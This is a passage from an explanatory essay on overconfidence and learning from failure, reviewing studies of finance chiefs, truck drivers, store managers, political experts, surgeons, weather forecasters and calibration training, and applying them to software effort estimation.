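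Other researchers have also found that failure feedback harmed learning. Keith, Horvath and colleagues (2021), in *Failure to Learn From Failure is Mitigated by Loss-Framing*, found this in two experiments with 260 people each. *Learning from failure* (2024) reports the same result from six experiments with 1,306 people in total. These results are surprising because, as *Learning from Failure with Self vs Task Focused Feedback* points out, decades of studies had suggested that feedback does more good when it corrects errors than when it confirms right answers.

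But the game may not measure learning properly. *Commentary on Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019)* argues that people who learn nothing from the feedback may stick with their first guess. Suppose someone picks the symbol on the left as the animal and ignores the feedback. She will later pick the symbol on the right as the non-living object. The game counts this second answer as correct if her first guess was correct and incorrect if it was wrong, although she learned nothing in either case.

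The size of this problem is easy to work out. Let L be the share of answers that people learn from the feedback, and c the share of the remaining answers that are consistent with their first guess:

score after success = L + (1 − L) × c

score after failure = L + (1 − L) × (1 − c)

If people learn 30% of the answers after both success and failure, and repeat their first answer on 70% of the other questions, they will score 79% after success and 51% after failure. They would seem to have learned nothing from failure, although they had learned equally from both. The commentary also describes an experiment that reproduced the effect without giving participants any feedback.

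Repeating the experiment with the same task can't solve this problem, and neither can the result for observers, since people who watch someone else play have no first guess of their own to stick to. *Reply to "A Tendency to Answer Consistently"* argues that consistency explains the results of some experiments, but not those of the original one. More recently, Fishbach (2026), in *Learning from Failure Is Like Learning from Unsolicited Advice*, accepts that a tendency to stay consistent and a wish to avoid painful information are both at work in the game and are hard to separate. The strongest remaining evidence that people stop paying attention is that those who were told they were wrong went on to remember fewer of their own answers than those who were told nothing.

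Keith and colleagues also found that the effect shrank when participants stood to lose money. When participants could earn $0.50 for each correct answer on the test, those who had succeeded earlier scored 1.23 standard deviations higher than those who had failed. When they started with the full amount and lost $0.50 for each wrong answer, the difference was only 0.26 standard deviations and not statistically significant. They suggest that the threat of a loss made people attend to their failures. However, presenting the payment as a gain or a loss had no significant effect on scores overall. The failure group did better when facing losses, but the success group seems to have done worse. If the commentary is right, the smaller difference means that people gave fewer consistent answers, not that they learned more.

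In the second experiment, some participants also saw the correct answer after each guess. This reduced the difference between success and failure from 0.71 to 0.31 standard deviations, though the reduction wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.084).

An overrun is more like this second experiment than the original game, because the developer learns the actual time as well as that she was wrong. She is also likely to have more at stake than $0.50, and Fishbach notes that experts avoid information about failure less than novices do, or even seek it out. Developers may therefore learn more from their failures than the telemarketers seemed to. But when the actual time falls outside a developer's 80% interval, she learns that she missed but not how confident she should have been.

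### Matching remedies to causes

A company that knows why its developers ignore past overruns can choose a suitable remedy. Recorded times from similar projects should help developers who don't consider past projects and those who misremember them, which is part of the appeal of reference class forecasting. They would be less help to a developer who accepts the figures but thinks her own project is different.

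| Why the overrun has no effect | Remedy this predicts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| She thinks only about her plan | Ask how this task could take as long as similar ones did | Removed the bias among students, but their errors were as large as before |
| She remembers the work as shorter than it was | Show her the recorded time | More accurate predictions in three experiments, though the figures may also have served as reminders |
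| She thinks the cause won't recur | Count all delays together, whatever their cause | Follows from the arithmetic, but the student experiments did not test it |
| She thinks she expected it | Write down the forecast and its probability beforehand | Norwegian developers did this, and most remained overconfident |
| She avoids thinking about failure | Show her the correct answer, or let her study other people's failures | Both reduced the gap between success and failure in a laboratory game, which may not measure learning properly |

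## Do other professionals learn from their own results?

In most experiments on why people disregard an overrun, the participants had little at stake. Economists have also studied people at work, recording what they expected and then what happened. The best of these studies cover finance chiefs, truck drivers and store managers. The evidence on political experts and doctors is less direct, but it covers results that are harder to interpret and failures that are harder to admit.

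### Finance chiefs after a miss

In a quarterly survey, finance chiefs forecast the next year's return on the S&P 500, a share index of large American companies. They also give a low figure that they think the return has a one-in-ten chance of falling below, and a high figure that they think it has a one-in-ten chance of exceeding. Together these form an 80% prediction interval. Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020), in *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, analysed 14,800 of these forecasts. In 4,643 cases, they could compare an interval with the actual return and with the interval the same person gave a year later.

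On average, the finance chiefs expected a return of 5.0%, and the market returned 5.0% over the period. But their intervals were far too narrow. The average interval was 14.3 percentage points wide, while covering 80% of annual returns since 1950 would require a width of 40.6 points. Only 31.5% of their intervals contained the actual return, 48.5 percentage points short of the 80% target. Forecasting the stock market is not their main job, but Ben-David, Graham and Harvey found in *Managerial Miscalibration* that executives who gave poor intervals for the market had similar problems with their own firms' prospects.

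Those who missed did learn something, widening their next interval by an average of 2.0 points, from 12.3. They also seem to have noticed which way they had missed. When the return was above their whole interval, they widened the part above their forecast by 38% and the part below it by 13%. Regression towards the mean could explain some of the widening, since someone who gives an unusually narrow interval is likely to miss and to give a wider one next time anyway. Boutros and colleagues still found evidence of learning after allowing for this.

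The change was much too small. Only about half of those who missed widened their next interval, and their hit rate that time was 29%, compared with 19% for the others. Before any adjustment for the person or the date, intervals grew by 1.6 points after a miss but shrank by 2.7 points after a hit. Since 72% of the intervals missed, they widened on balance by about 0.4 points a year. At that rate, the average finance chief's interval would take about 60 years to reach 40.6 points.

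Boutros and colleagues argue that people who follow Bayes' rule would behave much like this if they had too much faith in their first interval. In their model, a forecaster updates her belief about the variance of returns, which determines how wide her interval is. In a simplified form:

new variance = (N × old variance + distance²) ÷ (N + 1)

N is the number of years of returns that would carry as much weight as her belief, and the distance is the gap between the actual return and the one she expected. Suppose her interval is 12.3 points wide and the return is 17 points away from her forecast. If her belief carries as much weight as ten years of returns, her next interval should be about 18 points wide. To widen it by only 2 points, she would have to give her belief the weight of about 34 years of returns, all from a market roughly a quarter as volatile as the real one. She would be following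 Bayes' rule, but anyone with access to past returns could see that her prior was wrong.

The model also predicts that people revise less as they gain experience, because every year adds to N. In the data, a miss on the first response widened the next interval by 3.0 points, but by the ninth response a miss had no effect. The formula implies a smaller fall. For the same interval and surprise, even eight more years of returns should reduce the widening only to about 2.3 points. Some people may have settled on a width that felt right. The finance chief who made the most forecasts (44) began with an interval of 5 points. The running average rose to 13 points over the next 17 forecasts and was still about 13 at the end.

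People who started with the narrowest intervals learned the least. After a later miss, those whose first four intervals averaged less than 10 points widened their intervals by only 0.3 points, while those who had started above 20 points widened theirs by 7.4.

### Two years of weekly results

Truck drivers get a new result to learn from every week, whereas finance chiefs wait a year for each one, and by then some may have forgotten what they predicted. *Worker overconfidence* (Hoffman and Burks, 2020) studied 895 newly trained drivers at an American firm that paid most of them by the mile. Every week for up to two years, the drivers were asked through the truck's computer how many paid miles they expected to drive in the next pay week.

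At first, the drivers overestimated their weekly distance by about 500 miles, or 25% of the average. After 100 weeks they still overestimated it by 150 to 200 miles. The pattern was similar among drivers who stayed for at least 75 weeks, so it did not arise just because some people quit. The drivers answered only 28% of the weekly questions on average, but adjusting for observable differences between those who answered and those who didn't barely changed the results.

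The bias was hard for any one driver to see. A driver's weekly miles typically varied by about 700 because of weather, traffic, loading times and the jobs she happened to get. As a result, predictions were too high in 65% of weeks and too low in the other 35%.

Hoffman and Burks estimated how much drivers learned from each week's results. The formula for how much weight a driver should give her results is the same as the one for a developer's long-run bias. The drivers' predictions changed as if the standard deviation of their weekly miles were 1,673 instead of the actual 708. The table uses these estimates to show how an initial overestimate of 674 miles, the average in the model, would shrink.

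| Weeks of results | Weight drivers gave them | Weight under Bayes' rule | Remaining overestimate (miles) | Remaining under Bayes' rule (miles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.38 | 0.77 | 420 | 150 |
| 50 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 270 | 70 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 170 | 40 |

With the same starting belief, someone who followed Bayes' rule would have made more progress in 20 weeks than these drivers made in 100.

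The model doesn't show why the drivers learned so slowly. They may have thought that a single week meant very little, but Hoffman and Burks point out that people who ignore or forget their bad weeks would produce much the same pattern.

Another possibility is that the drivers reported what they hoped for rather than what they expected. To test this, the researchers recruited 272 drivers at a second firm and offered a randomly selected group up to $10 a week for accurate predictions. Later, they offered some drivers up to $50. Neither payment had a significant effect on the predictions. The estimates are imprecise, and the larger payment could have lowered predictions by as much as 181 miles. But the drivers were overestimating by about 250 miles, so even an effect that large would not have removed the whole bias.

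The drivers' employer may have had little reason to correct their overconfidence. Among drivers with similar past mileage, those who predicted 100 more miles a week were about 6% less likely to quit. In a simulation, removing the overconfidence made drivers about 5% better off but cut the firm's profit per driver from $4,099 to $1,142, because more drivers left soon after the firm had paid for their training. The simulation assumes that drivers were overconfident about their current job but not about other jobs. If they were overconfident about both, their overconfidence would do less to keep them at the firm.

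### Remembering a better rank

*Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory* (Huffman, Raymond and Shvets, 2022) tested directly whether people forget their bad results. The study covered 239 managers at a chain of food and drink stores. Every quarter, the firm ranks its managers on profit, sales growth, customer service and a senior manager's review, and sends them the full ranking. The firm treats this ranking as the main measure of a good manager and uses it to set a bonus, typically about 22% of basic pay.

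In late 2015, the researchers asked the managers to predict which fifth of the ranking they would finish in that quarter, and offered about $22 for a correct answer. They also asked the managers for their rank two quarters earlier, which the managers had received about two months before, and offered $1.50 for an answer within ten places.

Of the managers, 47% predicted a better fifth than they achieved, and 17% predicted a worse one. This alone does not prove that they were biased. A manager with little to go on might give the top fifth a 22% chance and each of the others slightly less. The top fifth would then be her best prediction, but if every manager made the same prediction, most would be wrong.

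Huffman and colleagues therefore used each manager's earlier results to calculate which fifth was most likely. Of the 77 managers with long enough records, 48% were more optimistic than this calculation and 21% were more pessimistic. Managers may have known things about their stores that the records did not show, but that would not easily explain why they were too optimistic so much more often than too pessimistic. Experience didn't seem to help either. About 36% of managers with less than two years in the job predicted the right fifth, compared with 35% of those with more.

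Their memories erred in the same direction. When asked about the earlier quarter, 56% remembered a rank more than ten places better than their real one, and 24% remembered one more than ten places worse. The managers at the very top remembered their ranks quite accurately. Those in the middle of the ranking also tended to remember a better rank, which forgetting and guessing alone would not explain, because their guesses should have been too high about as often as too low. Memories were most accurate for a part of the bonus that depended on a group of nearby stores, which reflects less on any one manager.

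Managers who remembered a better rank than they had achieved were about 20 percentage points more likely to be overconfident about their next rank. This figure is imprecise because the comparison includes only 75 managers. Among managers with similar actual results, those who remembered better ranks also predicted better ones. A manager's remembered rank was a better guide to her prediction than her actual rank in an analysis that accounted for earlier results, age, gender and experience.

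Huffman and colleagues think this fits the theory of motivated beliefs, in which people distort what they remember because they want to think well of themselves or stay motivated. A manager could then weigh her past results sensibly and still be overconfident, because she remembers them as better than they were. But overconfidence could also affect what managers report remembering, since someone who has forgotten her rank and believes she is a good manager may assume that it was a good one. Showing a random half of the managers their real ranks before they made a prediction would help to separate the two explanations. Each manager made only one prediction, so the study compares people with different memories and does not follow anyone's belief over time.

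Investors seem to make a similar mistake. The Conversation's *Why are investors so cocky?* describes research with about 900 investors, who remembered their past investments as performing better than they did. But the few Norwegian developers who recalled their hours a year later misremembered them in a way that made themselves look worse. Perhaps they cared less about their hours than store managers care about their rank.

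### "I was almost right"

A driver can forget a bad week, but her pay shows how many miles she drove. Political experts have more room to argue about their results. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, asked a range of experts to predict political and economic events in a project that lasted almost 20 years. Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment* that they rated the likelihood of three possible outcomes from 0 to 10, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election.

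In his 2005 book about the project, Tetlock used Bayes' rule to check whether experts changed their minds as much as they should have when their forecasts failed. CXO Advisory, an investment research site, lists three defences from the book: the timing was off, it was a close call, or it was bad luck.

The standard that Tetlock applied comes from the experts' own earlier probabilities, which makes it hard for them to call it unfair. Suppose an expert is 80% sure of her theory that a certain government is fragile. If she is right, she thinks there is an 80% chance that it will fall within two years. If a rival theory is right, she puts that chance at 40%. Two years later, the government is still in power. Survival had a probability of 20% under her theory and 60% under the rival one, so she should now be

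0.8 × 0.2 ÷ (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 57%

sure of her theory. If she says 75%, she has to explain why this result should count for less than her own figures imply.

"It was a close call" can be a good defence of a failed prediction. If the government survived a confidence vote by a single seat, that result may have had a 15% chance under her theory, because a fragile government that survives will usually do so narrowly. If it also had a 15% chance under the rival theory, it doesn't favour either, and she can stay 80% confident in her theory. But she has to apply the same reasoning when her prediction comes true. If the government had fallen by one seat, she should have treated that as weaker support for her theory than a landslide defeat.

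Being wrong about timing is usually a weaker excuse. Her 80% was a forecast for those two years, so the other 20% already included the chance of a later fall. Her theory may still turn out to be right, but she should be less sure of it and give a new date. If she keeps postponing the date without becoming less sure, she is making the same mistake as the developer who decides after each miss that she has improved again.

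Bad luck can reasonably explain one failure, but not many. If five out of ten of her 80% forecasts fail, and the events are independent, the chance that luck would produce a record at least that bad is only about 3%.

An expert may also lose media attention by being less certain. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said that experts who want a lot of media attention should not be diffident. CXO Advisory's summary also says that the media tend to seek out decisive experts over those who hedge. An expert may therefore sound more confident in public than she is, like a developer who gives a narrow interval to look competent.

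### Deaths in heart surgery

Surgeons have strong reasons to learn from failure. KC, Staats and Gino (2013), in *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure*, studied 71 surgeons in Massachusetts who were learning a new kind of bypass operation, performed while the heart is still beating. The data cover 6,516 operations over ten years. The researchers counted an operation as a failure if the patient died in hospital afterwards, which happened in about 3% of cases.

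They then estimated how earlier results were related to the risk that a surgeon's next patient would die, adjusting for the patient's age and illnesses and for lasting differences between surgeons and hospitals. Each of the surgeon's own earlier successes was associated with 0.7% lower odds of death, but each earlier death among the surgeon's own patients was associated with 19% higher odds. Each earlier death of a colleague's patient at the same hospital was associated with 3.5% lower odds, though the evidence for this is weak (p < 0.10). Colleagues' successes had no clear association with the odds of death.

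KC and colleagues suggest that surgeons blame their own failures on circumstances and other people's failures on what those people did, so they look for lessons only in other people's failures. This resembles the finding that people learned more from watching others fail in a laboratory game, and it does not have that game's problem with consistent answers. But the researchers had only records of operations, so they do not know what any surgeon thought had caused a death, or whether she changed her mind about it.

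The pattern also has other possible explanations. A surgeon may have started to receive sicker patients. The researchers found no link between a surgeon's past failures and the measured risk of her patients, but the patients may have differed in ways the records did not capture. A death might also have made a surgeon more hesitant, even if she correctly understood its cause. After a colleague's patient died, the hospital may have changed its procedures for everyone, which would improve results even if no surgeon had revised a belief.

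Surgeons who had more successes seemed to learn more from failure. The researchers estimated that a further death among a surgeon's own patients was associated with better later results only once the surgeon had performed about 276 successful operations. The surgeons in the study performed 92 each on average, so many probably never reached that point.

One death is also weaker evidence than it may seem. Suppose a surgeon wants to know whether her patients die at a typical rate of 3.5% or at twice that rate. A death doubles the odds of the higher rate, but 19 survivals in a row cancel that out. She may learn more by asking what went wrong in that operation than by counting deaths, though she can also find a plausible cause for a death that nobody could have prevented.

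A doctor who prescribes a drug could make the opposite mistake and revise too much after one bad outcome. Suppose that in a trial of 2,000 similar patients, 3% of those who took a blood thinner had a serious bleed. If the next patient she treats with it has one too, her estimate of the risk should rise from 3% to about 3.05%, which is no reason to stop prescribing the drug to patients who would benefit. But she will remember the patient who bled, and she can't see which of her other patients would have had a stroke without the drug. A developer who wants to know whether an AI tool saves her time has a similar problem, because she can't see how long the same task would have taken without it.

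### Speed, clarity and the cost of being wrong

These professions differ in how soon people see a result, how clear it is and what they lose by admitting a mistake. None of the studies measured these losses, so the last column of the table lists those that seem likely in each setting.

| Profession | Time until the result | Clarity of the result | What happened | Likely cost of admitting error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
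| Finance chiefs | One year | A public figure, though one year says little about the usual range | Intervals 2 points wider after a miss | Very little |
| Truck drivers | About a week | An exact figure, but strongly affected by luck | Overestimate fell from about 500 to 150–200 miles in two years | Accepting that the job pays less than they hoped |
| Store managers | Up to three months | An exact rank, partly affected by the store | No clear improvement with experience | Pride, as the firm links rank to being a good manager |
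| Political experts | Often years | Open to dispute | Experts defended failed forecasts | Reputation and media attention |
| Surgeons | The patient's hospital stay | A certain outcome with an uncertain cause | Worse results after their own patients' deaths | Guilt, reputation and possibly legal trouble |

Fast feedback wasn't enough to make the truck drivers accurate within a few months. They improved more than the finance chiefs over a similar period, but they also had about 50 times as many results. Clear feedback wasn't enough for the store managers, who received an exact rank and discussed their results with a senior manager every quarter.

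Pride cannot be the whole explanation either. Finance chiefs lose nothing by saying in a survey that the stock market is hard to predict, yet most continued to give intervals that were far too narrow. They may have been too confident in their first guess, or never compared it with past returns. Pride is a better explanation for the store managers, whose memories were more accurate when the result depended on a group of stores. Laboratory studies have produced conflicting results on whether people generally resist bad news about themselves, so the managers' behaviour may depend on how much importance their firm gave the ranking.

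The comparison is limited because the studies measured different things. Finance chiefs were wrong about how much the market varies, and drivers about their own averages. The ten Norwegian consultants showed that people can correct an average without becoming more realistic about their uncertainty. The five groups also differ in many ways besides the three in the table, so the table can't show which difference matters most.

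The truck drivers saw how far they had driven, but nobody told them how far off their predictions had been. Hoffman and Burks think such feedback might have made their overconfidence less persistent. Boutros and colleagues mention that weather forecasters, who get frequent feedback on their forecasts, are well calibrated. At the second trucking firm, the researchers told some drivers that truckers in general tend to be overconfident. Those drivers lowered their predictions somewhat, but the effect seemed to fade with time.

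## When does feedback improve judgement?

After several years of experiments, the US National Weather Service began adding a probability of rain to its public forecasts nationwide in 1965. If forecasters are well calibrated, it should rain on about 30% of the days for which they give a 30% chance. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) examined routine forecasts and experiments, and concluded that forecasters could give reliable probabilities for both rain and temperature.

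The temperature forecasts are closer to a developer's problem. In *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting*, Murphy and Winkler (1974) asked forecasters for a temperature range and the probability that the day's maximum or minimum would fall inside it. This is a prediction interval with a confidence level, the same format in which most of the Norwegian developers were overconfident.

A 1981 review of calibration research, whose summary appears in Daily Speculations' *Calibration of Probabilities* (2023), called forecasters "quite well calibrated" and noted that they had typically spent several years assessing probabilities.

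### Rain and pneumonia

Doctors did worse in a study that was also about their everyday work. *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 2009, first published in 1981) studied doctors at an outpatient clinic treating patients with possible pneumonia. The doctors overestimated the probability of pneumonia, but they recognised which symptoms were better predictors than others and seemed to take proper account of how common the disease was.

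The doctors could therefore tell which patients were more likely to be ill, but their probabilities were too high. By contrast, *Diagnostic verification of probability forecasts* reports that the National Weather Service's rain forecasts were relatively well calibrated but somewhat lacking in discrimination, the ability to tell rainy days from dry ones.

The two jobs differ in several ways that might explain why the forecasters were better calibrated.

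| | Rain | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Stating a probability | Part of the job | Unusual outside a study |
| Finding out the result | Soon, and for every forecast | Only if the doctor orders a test or hears from the patient again |
| Effect of the judgement on the result | None | Treatment may cure the patient |
| Cost of errors | Forecasts can be wrong in either direction | Missing a case is usually worse than a false alarm |

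Suppose a doctor gives antibiotics to 20 patients she thinks have pneumonia, and all 20 recover. Even if only five had pneumonia and the other 15 would have recovered without antibiotics, she may count all 20 as correct diagnoses. A forecaster who predicts rain on 20 days and sees it on only five can tell that 15 of the forecasts were wrong.

The last row suggests another explanation. A doctor who has decided to treat a patient as a precaution may give a high probability of illness to match that decision. Her estimates would then be too high even if she knew how often such patients are ill.

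### When experience teaches

Berndt Brehmer argued in 1980 that people do not learn probabilistic relationships from experience alone. Such relationships are hard to notice. Suppose 60% of tasks with vague specifications overrun, compared with 40% of tasks with clear ones. A developer who compares one task of each type will see the vague one overrun and the clear one finish on time in only 36% of cases (0.6 × 0.6). In 16% of cases she will see the reverse, and in the other 48% both tasks will overrun or both will finish on time.

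In 1992, James Shanteau emphasised the type of task experts face. Robin Hogarth instead classified learning environments. Gruschke and Jørgensen explain that he called an environment "kind" if people receive accurate feedback that leads to better judgements, and "wicked" if they do not. In 2009, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein set out two conditions: the environment must be regular enough to predict, and people must have a chance to learn its regularities.

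Weather forecasting meets both conditions. Pneumonia is also fairly regular, since symptoms help to predict it, but doctors have less chance to learn how often they are right. Racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players fit too. *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (Kelly and Mandel, 2024) lists them alongside weather forecasters as groups with timely feedback and excellent calibration.

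It is less clear whether these conditions can predict who will learn. If a kind environment is defined partly as one in which judgement improves, then people learn in kind environments by definition. A fair test would require classifying the environment before measuring people's judgement in it.

Gruschke and Jørgensen came close to such a test by giving developers deliberately favourable conditions, with small, similar tasks and immediate results. Most of the developers remained overconfident. Like the store managers' record, this suggests that prompt and accurate results are not enough to improve judgement, although the developers may have had too few tasks.

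World politics seems to be a counterexample in the other direction. Forecasting tournaments, in which people compete to give the most accurate probabilities, have found forecasters who stay well ahead of the rest from one year to the next, although some commentators have called world politics impossible to forecast. It can therefore be difficult to judge in advance whether an environment is regular enough.

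The conditions also don't predict the direction of people's errors. Kelly and Mandel note that intelligence analysts rarely receive timely feedback on their performance. As we might expect, the analysts were poorly calibrated in an analysis of over 2,000 of their forecasts, but they were underconfident. Other research found that this underconfidence was most pronounced where analysts were likely to face the most pressure to account for their judgements. An analyst who expects blame for a confident mistake has a reason to sound unsure, however much she learns about her own accuracy.

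### A two-year software project

Software projects have some regularities. Larger jobs tend to overrun more, for example, and people who have done similar work give better estimates. A project leader's main difficulty is the lack of results to learn from.

Suppose a practitioner's 80% intervals for total effort contain only 60% of results. She needs about 36 finished projects to have a four-in-five chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. If each project takes two years and she runs one at a time, that is 72 years of work. A weather forecaster who gives one temperature interval a day would have 36 results in just over five weeks, though the forecaster might need somewhat longer because one day's weather is related to the next.

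Updating the forecast every month would not solve the problem, because the leader would be making 24 forecasts of the same final result. If the client doubled the specification in the last month, all 24 might be wrong for the same reason.

She could instead forecast each two-week piece of work, which would give her about 50 results by the end of the project. This is the most practical way to make her environment more like a weather forecaster's. But even if she learns to predict the pieces accurately, she can still underestimate the project by leaving some out.

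Unlike the weather, a project's result can also depend on its forecast. A team that is running late may drop features to finish within the estimate, which makes the estimate look accurate even though the original work would have taken much longer. If the leader records only the hours and not what the team delivered, she may conclude that her estimates are better than they are.

### Two ways to improve a probability

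What feedback should contain depends on what is wrong with the forecasts. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result. The result counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. The score has three parts:

Brier score = b × (1 − b) + miscalibration − discrimination

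Here b is the share of cases in which the event happens, which the forecaster can't control. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each probability she states and how often the event happens when she states it. Discrimination is the average squared gap between those frequencies and b.

The table compares three invented managers who forecast whether tasks will finish on time. Half of the tasks do.

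| Manager's forecasts | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 100% or 0%, with 80% of them right | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 80% or 20%, with 80% on the right side | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

The manager who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts are useless for deciding which tasks need help. The manager who is always certain is badly calibrated but much more informative. She could match the third manager by saying 80% when she feels certain that a task will finish on time and 20% when she feels certain that it won't. To make that change, she only needs to know how often she is right, but to improve her discrimination she would have to learn more about what makes a task late.

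### Being told the result

Outcome feedback contains some information about both calibration and discrimination, but people have to work it out for themselves. The Norwegian experiments showed that developers often don't. Stone and Opel describe other experiments with conflicting results. Arkes and colleagues (1987) gave people five practice questions that looked easy but were hard, and told half of them how they had done. On the next 30 questions, those who had not been told were overconfident, while the others were, if anything, slightly underconfident.

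Stankov and Crawford (1997) found that people became more overconfident on a vocabulary test after outcome feedback. Petrusic and Baranski (1997) found that outcome feedback improved calibration when the questions were hard but not when they were easy.

Stone and Opel suggest that outcome feedback reduces overconfidence when it shows people accurately how well they are doing. Five failures on apparently easy questions are hard to overlook. This explanation is plausible, but by the same reasoning Developer A's five misses in a row should also have reduced his confidence, and they didn't. He could blame each miss on something about the task, which is harder to do with a general knowledge question.

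### Being told how well calibrated one is

Performance feedback gives a forecaster a ready-made tally of her accuracy. It might show, for instance, that she was right only 70% of the time when she said she was 90% sure. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people 11 sessions of 200 two-choice general knowledge questions. After each session, participants saw a graph of their calibration and several scores, and discussed them with a researcher for five to ten minutes.

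Participants' calibration clearly improved, and nearly all of the gain came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions showed the same pattern. One session therefore seems to be enough for most of the improvement, at least when people answer 200 similar questions in it. A developer might need years to collect that many results.

The training helped less with other tasks. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found a modest improvement on several related tasks that involved probabilities, but none on two others. About a third of the participants seemed to use probabilities quite appropriately on some tasks before training.

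According to Stone and Opel, Benson and Önkal (1992) tested how feedback on calibration and feedback on discrimination affected people's predictions of football games. Feedback on calibration improved their calibration, mainly by reducing overconfidence, but did not improve their discrimination. Feedback on discrimination improved neither. Someone who learns that she is bad at telling winners from losers still doesn't know what to look for in a team.

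Sharp and colleagues (1988) found the opposite in an experiment where performance feedback improved discrimination but not calibration. Stone and Opel think the method may have caused this. Participants left over a third of the questions unanswered, and the researchers excluded these. The feedback may also have led people to use a wider variety of probabilities, which can raise a discrimination score without people knowing any more.

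### Being told what to look for

Stone and Opel compared performance feedback with information about cues, the signs that help predict a result. They showed 84 students slides of artworks and asked how likely it was that each work came from the later of two periods. The students judged 100 slides, half easy and half hard, and later another 100.

In between, one group received personal feedback on their calibration, usually for two to five minutes each. Another heard a 30-minute lecture on the characteristics of each period. The third group had no training. The table shows the students' overconfidence in percentage points (negative numbers mean underconfidence) and the share of slides they placed in the correct period.

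| Training | Slides | Overconfidence before | Overconfidence after | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration feedback | Hard | 19 | 11 | 56% | 58% |
| Lecture | Hard | 18 | 18 | 57% | 71% |
| None | Hard | 19 | 17 | 58% | 60% |
| Calibration feedback | Easy | 4 | −2 | 73% | 75% |
| Lecture | Easy | 4 | 11 | 74% | 81% |
| None | Easy | 5 | 2 | 75% | 79% |

The lecture taught students to recognise the periods but did not make their confidence more realistic. On the easy slides, it made them more overconfident, because their confidence rose more than their accuracy. Stone and Opel think the lecture presented the characteristics as firmer rules than they were. The students knew they had learned something but had no way to tell how much.

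Calibration feedback reduced overconfidence but did not improve discrimination. Compared with no training, the benefit was clearest on the hard slides (p = 0.05), while on the easy ones it could be due to chance (p = 0.21). The researchers had specifically advised these students to avoid extreme probabilities where appropriate, and afterwards the students mostly gave probabilities between 30% and 70%. They may have learned to be more cautious in general rather than to recognise which of their answers were doubtful.

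This distinction could help explain why reviews didn't make the Norwegian developers' confidence more realistic. The developers wrote a lot about why their estimates had been wrong, which is information about cues, but little about how often they had been wrong. Like the students who heard the lecture, they may have felt they understood the work better without knowing how much their accuracy had improved.

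For a single best estimate, however, information about the task and its cues seems to matter most. In a 1989 review that Stone and Opel describe, Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor distinguished information about the task, about a person's own way of judging, and about how accurate those judgements were. Later experiments by Balzer and others found that information about the task produced most of the improvement, and that neither of the others added anything. But those experiments measured only how closely judgements followed the results, not whether people knew how uncertain their judgements were.

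A company that wants more accurate estimates should therefore tell its developers which task features have been associated with higher effort in the past. If it also wants realistic confidence levels, it needs to show each developer her hit rate. Stone and Opel recommend including both types of feedback in training.

### Better calibrated or just less confident?

When people start out overconfident, a general increase in caution looks like better calibration. Kelly and Mandel tested a commercial course on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts, and could tell the two apart because the analysts were overconfident on one task and underconfident on another. The course takes three to four hours and includes six tests of general knowledge, with feedback on both the answers and the trainee's calibration.

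The course also teaches trainees to check their own confidence. Suppose a trainee is 80% sure of an answer. She imagines choosing between winning $1,000 if her answer is right and winning $1,000 if a wheel with an 80% chance of paying out stops in her favour. If she prefers to bet on her answer, she should raise her confidence, and if she prefers the wheel, she should lower it. When she has no preference, she has found the probability she really believes.

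This helps her express her belief consistently, but it can't show whether the belief is accurate. Developer A might well have been willing to bet on his estimates at 70%. The course therefore also asks trainees to assume that their answer is wrong and explain why, and to start with very wide intervals.

Before and after the course, the analysts judged 20 true-or-false statements about which of two cities had more people, and gave 90% intervals for the populations of 20 cities. Across both tests, their intervals contained the true population about 56% of the time. On the true-or-false statements, they were right about 12 percentage points more often than they expected.

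After the course, the analysts' overconfidence about their intervals fell by 1.17 standard deviations, but their underconfidence about the true-or-false statements rose by 0.37. Analysts who improved more on one task did not tend to improve more on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course lowered the analysts' confidence rather than making them better at judging when to be confident.

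Average overconfidence across the two tasks fell from 21 points to 1, but this near-perfect result is misleading because the remaining overconfidence on one task cancelled out the underconfidence on the other.

The study had no comparison group, so some of the change may have come from taking the test twice. The course was also one-sided. Its tables showed two levels of overconfidence but only one of underconfidence, and trainees heard several times that most people are overconfident. A more balanced course might do better. Still, the result is a reason for companies to measure developers' calibration before training them, because the course might have helped Developer A but made Developer F even more underconfident about the narrow range.

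Training doesn't always help, even when it includes feedback on performance. Kelly and Mandel's examples of training that didn't help include a 2023 trial by Doussau and colleagues on predicting the results of cancer trials. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025) argues that people who want to improve decisions should begin with a clear and consistent test of whether someone's judgement is working, instead of cataloguing more biases. The analysts' results suggest that such a test should include more than one type of question.

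### Training for forecasting tournaments

The largest trials of training took place in tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015. University groups competed to forecast events such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports on the first two years of one group, the Good Judgment Project, which randomly assigned forecasters to training or no training, and to work alone or with others.

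The main training that Mellers and colleagues tested took about 45 minutes. It taught people to check how often similar events had happened, average estimates from different sources, extend past trends and watch for biases such as overconfidence. They found that it improved both calibration and discrimination. This fits Stone and Opel's argument that each needs its own training, because the training combined advice about calibration with advice about where to find useful information.

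Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) followed the training over four years in *Developing expert political judgment*. The table shows average Brier scores for people who worked alone. The tournament added up the squared errors for every possible outcome, so scores ranged from 0 to 2. A forecast of 50% on a question with two outcomes would score 0.5.

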